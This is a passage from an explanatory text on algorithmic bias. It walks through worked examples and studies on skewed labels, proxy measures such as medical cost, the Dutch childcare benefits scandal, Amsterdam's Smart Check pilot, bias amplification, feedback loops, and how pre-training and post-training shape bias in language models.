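Equal weighting helps women but hurts men, because the bank now lends to everyone with a career break, including men with a break, 60% of whom default. Accuracy still differs between the two groups because one score has to cover two different situations. Only the extra information in the last row helps the women without hurting the men. But that row is based on five women, so one more default would have lowered their score from 80% to 60%. Counting each of them 19 times does not make the sample more reliable.

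Large neural networks add another difficulty because they can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any error to reweight. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average. This helped little until they also kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. With both changes, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

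Setting a separate threshold for each group changes the decisions without changing the model. The bank could still score women with career breaks at 42% but lend to women above 40% and men above 50%. Those women would get their loans, but the lower threshold would also apply to all other women, including those whose scores were right. The bank would have to know each applicant's sex and treat men and women differently because of it, which discrimination law may forbid. In a police search, the system would first have to guess the race of the person in the photograph. A higher threshold for Black suspects would then reduce false matches among them but also miss more true matches.

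An equal number of examples does not guarantee equal accuracy either. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their hours of audio predicted, perhaps because they have less in common with the languages that dominate its training data. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) found that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps between men and women, which differed strongly between the two collections of X-rays. Some causes lie outside the training data. NIST traces many false negatives to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person, which the operator needs to correct by fixing the lighting or moving the camera.

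## Inaccurate data, wrong labels and stand-in measures

A dataset with plenty of people from every group can still produce a skewed model if its labels are wrong more often for one group than for another.

### How uneven errors look like a difference in risk

Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 100 people (10%) made an error in their claim. Inspectors catch 20% of the errors in group A and 40% in group B, perhaps because they visit B's neighbourhoods more often. The records therefore show 20 errors for A (2%) and 40 for B (4%). The other 140 people who made errors are recorded as having claimed correctly.

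A model trained on these records rates group B as twice as risky. If the agency investigates everyone who scores above 3%, it will investigate nobody in group A and everyone in group B, including 900 people who made no error.

If the inspectors had caught 30% of the errors in both groups, the records would show 3% for each. That is far too low, but it would not lead the model to treat the groups differently. More data would not help, because inspecting another 100,000 people in the same way would only make the figures of 2% and 4% more precise.

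Testing the model on held-back records would not expose the problem, because the same inspectors produced those records. The table compares three models by their average squared error. The engineers can calculate only the first column, because the second requires knowing what the inspectors missed.

| Model's scores | Error against the records | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for A, 4% for B | 0.0290 | 0.0950 |
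| 3% for everyone | 0.0291 | 0.0949 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.0340 | 0.0900 |

The engineers' test ranks the model that wrongly separates the groups first and the model with the correct scores last, because it measures how well a model predicts what inspectors will write down. The inspectors overlook the same kinds of errors in the training records and the test records, so a model that learns this pattern does well on both.

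To find the problem, the agency needs a measure that doesn't depend on its usual inspections. It could choose 500 people at random from each group and check all their claims thoroughly. It would find about 50 errors in each group and realise that its inspectors had been missing more in group A. Arrest records have a similar weakness as a measure of crime, because police find more crime where they look harder.

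### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Organisations often have no direct record of what they want to predict, so they use something easier to measure. For example, American health systems wanted to find the sickest patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing support and more appointments, but the software they used predicted medical costs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict what each patient would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

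The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. A simple count would not have revealed a problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the hospital put forward automatically. The software also passed a test against its own label, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995.

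The researchers found the gap by comparing patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

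To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, stopping when the next pair was equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also used the hospital's data to train three new models that were identical except for the label. The table shows who was in the top 3% of each model's scores.

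| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its own label measured and had some success at finding what the other labels measured. An engineer might reasonably have picked any of them, but the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

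Choosing cost made some sense, since insurers record it well and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower costs overall. Illness is closer to the programme's purpose, but it is also a stand-in, because the sickest patients are not always the ones extra nursing would help most.

Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the gap. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

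When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than the white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the rest of the model. The difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

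According to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, the new model predicted the number of chronic illnesses, which the 84% figure also measures. If doctors leave more illnesses undiagnosed in Black patients, the new label undercounts those patients' illnesses, and this test can't detect the error.

### When the instrument is wrong

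Instruments, like doctors' diagnoses, can be less accurate for some groups. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin.

Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen level of 87%, but the oximeter shows 87% for the one with lighter skin and 91% for the one with darker skin. If a hospital uses oximeter readings as labels to train a model that predicts which patients will fall below 90%, the second patient's label will be wrong even if the nurse copied the reading correctly. Testing the model against more oximeter readings would repeat the mistake, but a laboratory test of blood from an artery would reveal it.

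The oximeter does less damage if its readings are only an input to the model and the labels come from laboratory tests. Engineers who compared results by skin tone would then see that the model underestimated the danger to darker-skinned patients.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

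The authority had used a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, and officials checked those it selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the case as discrimination by algorithm. But the skew could have come from past records, the features people chose, or how officials used the scores.

The clearest evidence concerns the features. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that Amnesty's researchers found one of them was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", which Amnesty says gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the tax authority developed the risk criteria itself and treated dual nationality and low income as warning signs. People chose these criteria, which could have produced discrimination even with perfect records.

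The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022), parents of foreign descent were eight times more likely than parents of Dutch descent to be selected for further checks based on the model in 2014. That figure combines the effects of nationality, income and everything else in the model. Isolating the effect of nationality would require rerunning the model without it, and income could still act as a proxy for it.

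Flawed records may have made things worse. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it adjusted itself to the cases it processed. If officials had examined foreign parents more closely, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, as the inspectors did with group B. This explanation is plausible, but the Institute's figures do not measure it.

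Officials imposed the harshest consequences when they recorded a parent as guilty of "intentional/gross negligence", which usually meant repaying the entire benefit, even if the family could not afford it. NL Times reports that parents with a foreign background were seven times more likely to receive this label, and still five times more likely in 2018.

Some of that gap could have come from the model. If officials treated everyone it selected alike, an eightfold gap in selection could produce a similar gap in negligence labels. Across all kinds of supervision, however, parents of foreign descent were on average at most twice as likely to face action, which suggests that what happened after selection mattered too. The tax authority was also pursuing parents before the model launched in 2013. Politico reports that the authority ordered Chermaine Leysner in 2012 to repay benefits going back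 to 2008.

The model, which took nationality into account, helped decide which families officials checked. But a risk score led only to a check, and the repayment policy turned a suspected mistake into a ruinous debt. This evidence doesn't show exactly how much of the blame belongs to each.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was supposed to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigating. It was also supposed to flag fewer people while finding more applications with errors. The city used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age.

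The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, points to two weaknesses in the data. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement, and more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

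The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group, which is one of several competing definitions. It tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

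Caseworkers' prejudice does not seem to explain the mistake. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they made the opposite one, as they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals. However, the labels came from the outcomes of full investigations, and investigators may have had different biases from the caseworkers who did the first screening.

Investigators also decided which of the model's flags counted as wrong. If they were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would have confirmed some mistaken flags, and the true gap would be wider than the measured one. The city's fairness test could not rule this out, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training labels.

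The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between the label and features more common among non-Western applicants. When the city tested the new model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

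In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The extra investigations probably occurred because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were suspect, which made the threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The city had tuned the weights to one set of applicants and then used the model on another. Chance may also have contributed, because there were so few applications in each group.

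Staff wanted another year to improve the model. But they could not rule out that it was discriminating, and any mistakes would harm real applicants. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

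The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, omits the outcome of the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging applications and as treating almost all the groups tested more equally.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision with its own bias. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission set up after the childcare scandal went further than Amsterdam in June 2026 and advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services.

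Ending profiling would not by itself make enforcement even-handed. The fraud unit of UWV, a national benefits agency, fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis described in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Unless those people broke the rules more often and more seriously, the fines would be poor labels for a future fraud model.

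## How outputs become more skewed than the data

A fraud model trained on the fines UWV imposed would inherit the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch surnames. It could also widen that gap, which researchers call bias amplification.

### Measuring amplification

Bias amplification is the difference between groups in a model's outputs minus the difference in its data. Wang and colleagues use this measure in their study of automated marking. Suppose human markers give the top score to 30% of answers by fluent speakers and 10% of answers by English learners, a gap of 20 points. If the model gives the top score to 31% and 7%, the gap is 24 points and the amplification is 4 points. Zero means the model preserved the gap, and a negative result means the model narrowed or reversed it.

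Two kinds of error produce the change: false positives, which here are answers wrongly given the top score, and false negatives, which are answers wrongly denied it. The table shows each as a share of all the group's answers.

| | Fluent speakers | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores from human markers | 30% | 10% |
| False positives | 4% | 1% |
| False negatives | 3% | 4% |
| Top scores from the model | 31% | 7% |

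Amplification is the learners' false negatives minus their false positives, plus the fluent speakers' false positives minus their false negatives, here (4 − 1) + (4 − 3) = 4 points. This total can hide how often the model wrongly denies the top score. Among those who earned the top score, the model denies it to 4 of every 10 learners but only 3 of every 30 fluent speakers. If false positives and false negatives were equal within each group, amplification would be zero, but strong learners would still lose marks.

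Wang and colleagues trained a model on a small sample of answers to each of five science questions. The model slightly widened the gap in top scores on all five, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, or 3% to 9% of the original gap. These figures exclude any unfairness in the human markers' scores, because those scores are the baseline.

### Why the best guess exaggerates

Scarce examples are one cause of amplification, but it can also occur with plenty of data. Suppose a model labels the cook in each of 100 pictures as a man or a woman. Seventy of the cooks are women, but the pictures give no clue about which ones. A model that always answers "woman" is wrong 30% of the time. A model that answers "woman" for a random 70% of the pictures is wrong 42% of the time, because it mislabels 30% of the women (21 pictures) and 70% of the men (another 21). Always answering "woman" therefore produces the fewest errors,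 but it labels 100% of the cooks as women when only 70% are.

The model exaggerates the skew less when it has better evidence. If half the pictures showed the cook clearly, the model would get those right and answer "woman" for the rest, so women would make up 85% of its answers.

The exaggeration comes from turning a score into a single answer. A score of 70% for "woman" would have been accurate. In the loan example, the bank's cut-off of 0.8 likewise turned a 20-point gap in repayment between north and south into a 100-point gap in approvals.

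An early paper on the problem, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), showed that models amplified gender bias when they predicted several linked things at once, such as an activity and the person doing it. It proposed constraining the predictions across the whole collection of pictures, for instance by keeping the share of women among the predicted cooks close to the share in the training data. If the pictures gave no clues to gender, this would raise the error rate in the cook example from 30% to 42%, because the model would have to choose at random which 30 cooks to label as men. With some clues, it could switch the answers it was least sure of and lose less accuracy.

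### When the comparison is wrong

An image generator could in principle match the 70:30 split in its training data, because no single picture of "a cook" is correct and the software produces a different one each time.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the ratio of men to women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with the ratio in its training images. At first, the image generator seemed to amplify the bias considerably. But the training captions often stated the person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. When the researchers allowed for differences of this kind, the amplification shrank drastically.

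Captions can make a generator's outputs more skewed than its training data. Suppose the data contain pictures of 70 male and 30 female mechanics. The captions call 20 of the women "female mechanic" and everyone else just "mechanic". Of the 80 pictures with the plain caption, 70 (87.5%) show men. A generator that learned the captions perfectly would therefore draw men 87.5% of the time when someone typed "mechanic". This matches the share of men in pictures with that caption, though it looks like amplification when compared with the 70% in the whole collection.

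A person who types "mechanic" still sees too few women, whatever the cause. But the finding affects the choice of remedy, because better captions would help in this case and a new training method might not.

Word counts in the training text can also be a poor guide to a model's skew. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, studied a model trained on one hospital's notes to fill in missing words. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, hid a word in each and varied only the description of the patient, for example from "white male" to "Black female". Of 32 statistically significant differences in the model's predictions, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes. For example, "requested" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.5 times in white patients', but the model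 rated it less likely for Black patients.

Soetan calls these reversals amplification. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a reversal is negative amplification, so the audit is evidence that the model departs from its data, but not that it widens the gaps in that data. Even that evidence is weak. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests they come from only about 2,100 words. Two of the reversals rest on the word "agreed", which appeared in the notes almost equally often for Black and white patients (5.4 and 5.2 times). Soetan also acknowledges that explicit descriptions such as "Black female" may be rare in real notes, in which case the model may have been responding to unfamiliar wording.

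### Predictive policing as a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs determine what data it learns from next. For example, predictive policing software directs patrols based on crime records. The patrols find crime where they are sent, and those crimes are added to the records the software learns from next.

Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for the north of a city and blue balls for the south. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

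Suppose a patrol has a 30% chance of discovering a crime in either district, but old records have left the urn 60% red. On an average day, the police add 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 red balls and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 blue ones. The new balls are also 60% red, so they don't correct the skew. Chance can push the split either way, especially early on, when there are few balls in the urn.

Now suppose a patrol has a 30% chance of finding a crime in the north and a 20% chance in the south, and the urn starts half red. The police add an average of 0.15 red balls and 0.10 blue ones a day, so 60% of the new balls are red. Once the urn is 60% red, they add 0.18 and 0.08, and 69% of the new balls are red. Because the share of red is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, the north's share of patrols climbs towards 100%, although patrols there are only one and a half times as likely to find a crime.

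The police can break the loop by giving less weight to crimes they discover in places they visit often. If 60% of patrols go north and the other 40% go to the second area, dividing the discovery rates of 0.18 and 0.08 by 0.6 and 0.4 recovers the true crime rates of 30% and 20%. Ensign and Friedler show that correcting the inputs this way lets the system learn the true rates without changing the software. Including crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the police patrol, weakens the loop but does not remove it.

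The urn model assumes constant crime rates, so it doesn't account for patrols deterring crime, and its "true rate" covers only crime that a patrol could discover. But it shows that a runaway feedback loop can occur even if every record is accurate.

### Models that learn from other models

Language models can form a similar loop, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists bias amplification among the risks of this synthetic data, along with model collapse, in which rare material disappears over successive rounds of training.

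Rare material can disappear even if each model copies its data faithfully. Suppose 1% of a model's training texts are in a minority dialect, and the model writes 100 texts to train its successor, each with a 1% chance of being in that dialect. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.99^100, or 37%. The successor would have no examples to learn from and could not pass the dialect on. With 1,000 texts, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Real training sets are far larger, so mainly much rarer material is at risk. Adding fresh human writing in each round would bring some of it back.

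People can also carry bias from one model to the next. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. They argue that these decisions enter the next model's training data, so bias compounds over generations. The experiments support the claim that people copy a model's bias, but the compounding is still a prediction.

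Outputs can drift even when nobody retrains a model. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a person, such as someone doing sports or feeling happy. The second model described the picture, and the generator drew a new one from the description. As the cycle repeated, the people in the pictures tended to look younger, and in pictures of emotions they also became more likely to look female. A company that links models in this way could get skewed results that testing each model once would miss.

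### Stereotypes from early luck

A model can also form a stereotype about a group that does not appear in its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 jobs in a fictional city, choosing each time between four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player learns at once whether each hire succeeded and tries to get as many successes as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

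The first Tufa doctor will therefore probably succeed. A player who sticks with what worked then hires another Tufa doctor and never learns that an Aima would have done just as well. The total number of successes does not reveal the skewed hiring, because every way of filling the jobs succeeds 90% of the time on average.

The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. They gave each player a score from 0 to 2, where 0 meant that every group was spread evenly over the four types and 2 meant that each group was confined to one type.

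| Who assigned the jobs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Leading language models of 2025 | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model | 1.83 |

Which group ended up in which type of job varied between runs about as much for the models as for people, so most of the stereotypes must have formed during the game. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, its choices varied less between runs, so the invented names or their order in the prompt may have influenced it.

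The models also explored too little in a version where the groups were not equally good. Each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 hires, the two models tested named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of hires did not help, because the models' early hiring choices had kept them from collecting the evidence they needed.

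Real employers know more about applicants than which group they belong to. The researchers also ran a similar game about where to resettle refugees. Adding each person's age and education reduced the sorting by ethnic group, in most models to near the random level. Irrelevant details such as hair colour reduced it less. Real employers also wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, so a stereotype might take longer to form than in the game.

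Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time the player hired from the same group for the same type of job, brought almost every model below the random level, though Google's Gemini remained biased. If groups do differ in their chances of success, for example because of schooling, the bonus can lead to fewer successful hires.

Models can also pick up a bias from descriptions of other people's behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of what people had done in situations where their actions clearly did not reveal their preferences. The models still followed the majority. The experiments concerned economic choices, not social groups, but Yechiam and Tarabeih warn more broadly that models could learn to reproduce human biases from scientific papers about them.

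### Whether clean data would be enough

Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that cleaner training data are valuable but unlikely to be enough to fix biased outputs, partly because studies typically find that models exaggerate the biases in their data. Seshadri and colleagues' result shows why it is important to check what each of those studies compared. The other mechanisms are a stronger reason to think cleaner data won't be enough, because the cook example, the urn and the hiring game all produce skewed outputs from accurate records.

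The 40 hires were also data, and they were poor data because the model had tried too few combinations. But no provider could have cleaned them in advance, since they did not exist until someone used the model. The remedies are changes to how an organisation uses the system: where it sets the threshold, how it weights new records and what goal it gives the model.

Tests before release can also miss the problem. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard bias test of separate questions, sorted the invented groups more strongly in the hiring game. A tester can catch this only by letting the model make a long series of decisions and comparing how the groups fare at the end.

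## Bias in language models and the stage of training it comes from

A provider that finds a bias in a finished language model has to decide which stage of training to change. The bias may come from pre-training on web pages and books, or post-training may have added or enlarged it. Outsiders can best tell which happened when the provider publishes both the finished model and the version from before post-training. Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, have done so for some of their models.

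### What pre-training supplies

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 copies of open models saved at different points in training. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded which one each model rated more probable. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, from the Allen Institute, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The preference then changed little, even during post-training.

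The researchers also counted how often words occur together in samples of the models' training text. The more strongly the text linked a group to the stereotyped word instead of its opposite, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps and remained after post-training.

The researchers compared 25 models that differed only in their mixture of training text, and found that changing the mixture did not reliably reduce bias. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to even on two tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a three-to-one mixture of two collections had a stereotype score of 63.5%, higher than for either collection alone (61.9% and 61.0%), although differences of this size could partly be chance. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers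 need to address bias during pre-training. Their results support the view that post-training leaves these stereotypes in place, but don't yet show what to do instead.

Models can also learn false associations from web data. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women look younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. They also found that nine language models trained on internet text associate women with youth. When ChatGPT wrote some 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average, according to a press release from Nature Asia. When the researchers asked it to rate the résumés, it rated older men higher. ChatGPT had already gone through post-training, which evidently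 did not remove the pattern.

### Hiring choices before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested how post-training affects hiring decisions. They used public labour data on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, to generate 100 candidates for each occupation with different education, experience, grades and skills. Every résumé came in eight versions, each stating a different combination of male or female, white or Black, and disabled or not disabled.

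A model read the résumés of two different candidates, in random order, and answered "1" or "2". Each of 29 models made 70,800 such choices. Because the two candidates differed in qualifications as well as identity, the researchers separated these influences with a regression:

log(P₁ / P₂) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in order)

P₁ and P₂ are the chances that the model picks the first and second candidate. If the candidates differ only in group, the ratio of these chances is *e*^β. For women in the 20 post-trained models, β was 0.119, so the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (*e*^0.119 = 1.13), or about 53 times in 100 choices between the two. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than identical white ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than identical non-disabled ones. Every post-trained model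 favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The effect of disability was less consistent across models, and the 6% figure is an average.

Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions to isolate the effect of post-training. The table converts the published coefficients into choices between two otherwise identical candidates.

| Candidate and rival | Times chosen in 100, before post-training | Times chosen in 100, after | Growth in β |
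|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6 | 53.2 | 396% |
| Black against white | 50.5 | 52.4 | 413% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1 | 47.8 | 152% |

The percentages in the last column are large partly because the effects started close to zero. Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything on the résumé, including qualifications. Post-training raised the weight they put on each qualification by 235% to 352%. A model that picks candidates at random treats all groups equally but is useless to an employer. Similarly, Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight commercial AI platforms and found that some models that looked unbiased could not properly evaluate candidates and relied on matching keywords.

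Dividing each group effect by the effect of a year's education allows for this. In the ten pairs, being a woman helped a candidate as much as about 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 after. Being Black helped as much as 0.9 extra years before and 1.0 after. Being disabled hurt as much as having 1.6 fewer years before and 0.9 fewer after. Measured against the other four qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 16% to 53%, and the disability penalty shrank by 25% to 41%.

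Post-training therefore made identity matter more in the final choice, mostly while making everything else on the résumé matter more too. This suggests that increases of about 400% overstate how strongly post-training singled out race and gender. Even so, a disabled candidate's chances against an equally qualified rival got worse.

The post-trained models also gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience. When a résumé listed no work experience, the models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more heavily than their rivals. Of the three groups, disabled candidates got the least extra credit and the largest extra penalty.

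### Whether the post-training data explain the disability penalty

Olmo-3, from the Allen Institute, is the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the 110,295 safety examples among the 2.15 million in its post-training dataset. Disability came up in 4.6% of the safety examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that advocate a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

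The researchers suggest that this imbalance helps explain why post-training raised the chances of women and Black candidates but not those of disabled candidates. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across three groups in one model family. The safety examples make up only 5% of the dataset, and the researchers did not classify the rest.

Ranking the groups by their number of equal-standing examples only partly matches their order in the results. Race had about a tenth more of these examples than gender, but women gained more than Black candidates across the ten pairs. The order did match when the researchers measured how stating each trait affected the larger Olmo-3 model's internal calculations. Post-training shifted those calculations most in favour of Black candidates, then women, then disabled candidates. Even so, a shortage of supportive examples explains a smaller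 advantage more easily than it explains a deeper penalty.

A stronger test would be to post-train the same model again with more examples about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks. Anyone with enough computing power could try this with Olmo-3.

### The comparison with human employers

Bias in the models follows a different pattern from discrimination by people. Wang, Shen and Thaler took their main human figures from a meta-analysis of 169 experiments between 2005 and 2020, in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications. The table shows how often each group succeeded relative to its comparison group. The model figure for race is 9% here, not 8%, because the researchers averaged the models differently.

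| Group | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Black people, compared with white people | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled people, compared with non-disabled people | 41% less often | 6% less often |

The comparison is rough because employers decided whether to respond to an application and could respond to several, while the models had to choose one of two candidates whose race, gender and disability status were listed in a separate box. The result also depends on which human study is used. In a large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, which the researchers used as a check, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses. Compared with that experiment, the models' gap was similar in size but in the opposite direction.

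The same researchers point out that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of firms, whereas the preferences they measured appeared in models from every company they tested. An applicant rejected by one biased manager can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the other employers use models with the same bias.

### Associations that post-training can leave in place

A model that treats a group equally or favourably in one test may still show prejudice in another. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with texts in African American English and in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy" and its counterpart "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models about the person who wrote each text, without mentioning race.

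The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they also chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used the dialect. The five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among white Americans' leading stereotypes of Black people in a 1933 study.

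When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, but for the dialect they were all negative. Both models had gone through post-training with human feedback, and Hofmann and colleagues argue that this hid the prejudice without removing it. Newer models have replaced all those they tested, so the result doesn't show that current models have dialect prejudice, but it is a reason to test them for it.

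The difference between direct and indirect questions may also explain why Yahia's team found that post-training changed little while Wang's found large changes. Yahia's team measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability. Wang's team asked models to make a decision when race and gender were explicit, a situation that post-training might teach a model to handle. Consistent with this explanation, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that post-training generally raised the expertise models expressed when prompts named a demographic group and an occupation, but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

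### Why hiring audits reach opposite results

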